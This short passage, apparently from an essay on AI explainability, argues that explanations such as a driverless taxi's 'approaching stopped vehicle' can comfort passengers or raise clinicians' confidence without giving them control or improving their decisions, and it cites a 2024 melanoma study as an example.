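A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no controls. The explanation "approaching stopped vehicle" might make a sudden stop less alarming, but it would not prevent another. It could also lead the passenger to trust a faulty car. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations similarly raised clinicians' confidence while barely improving their diagnoses.
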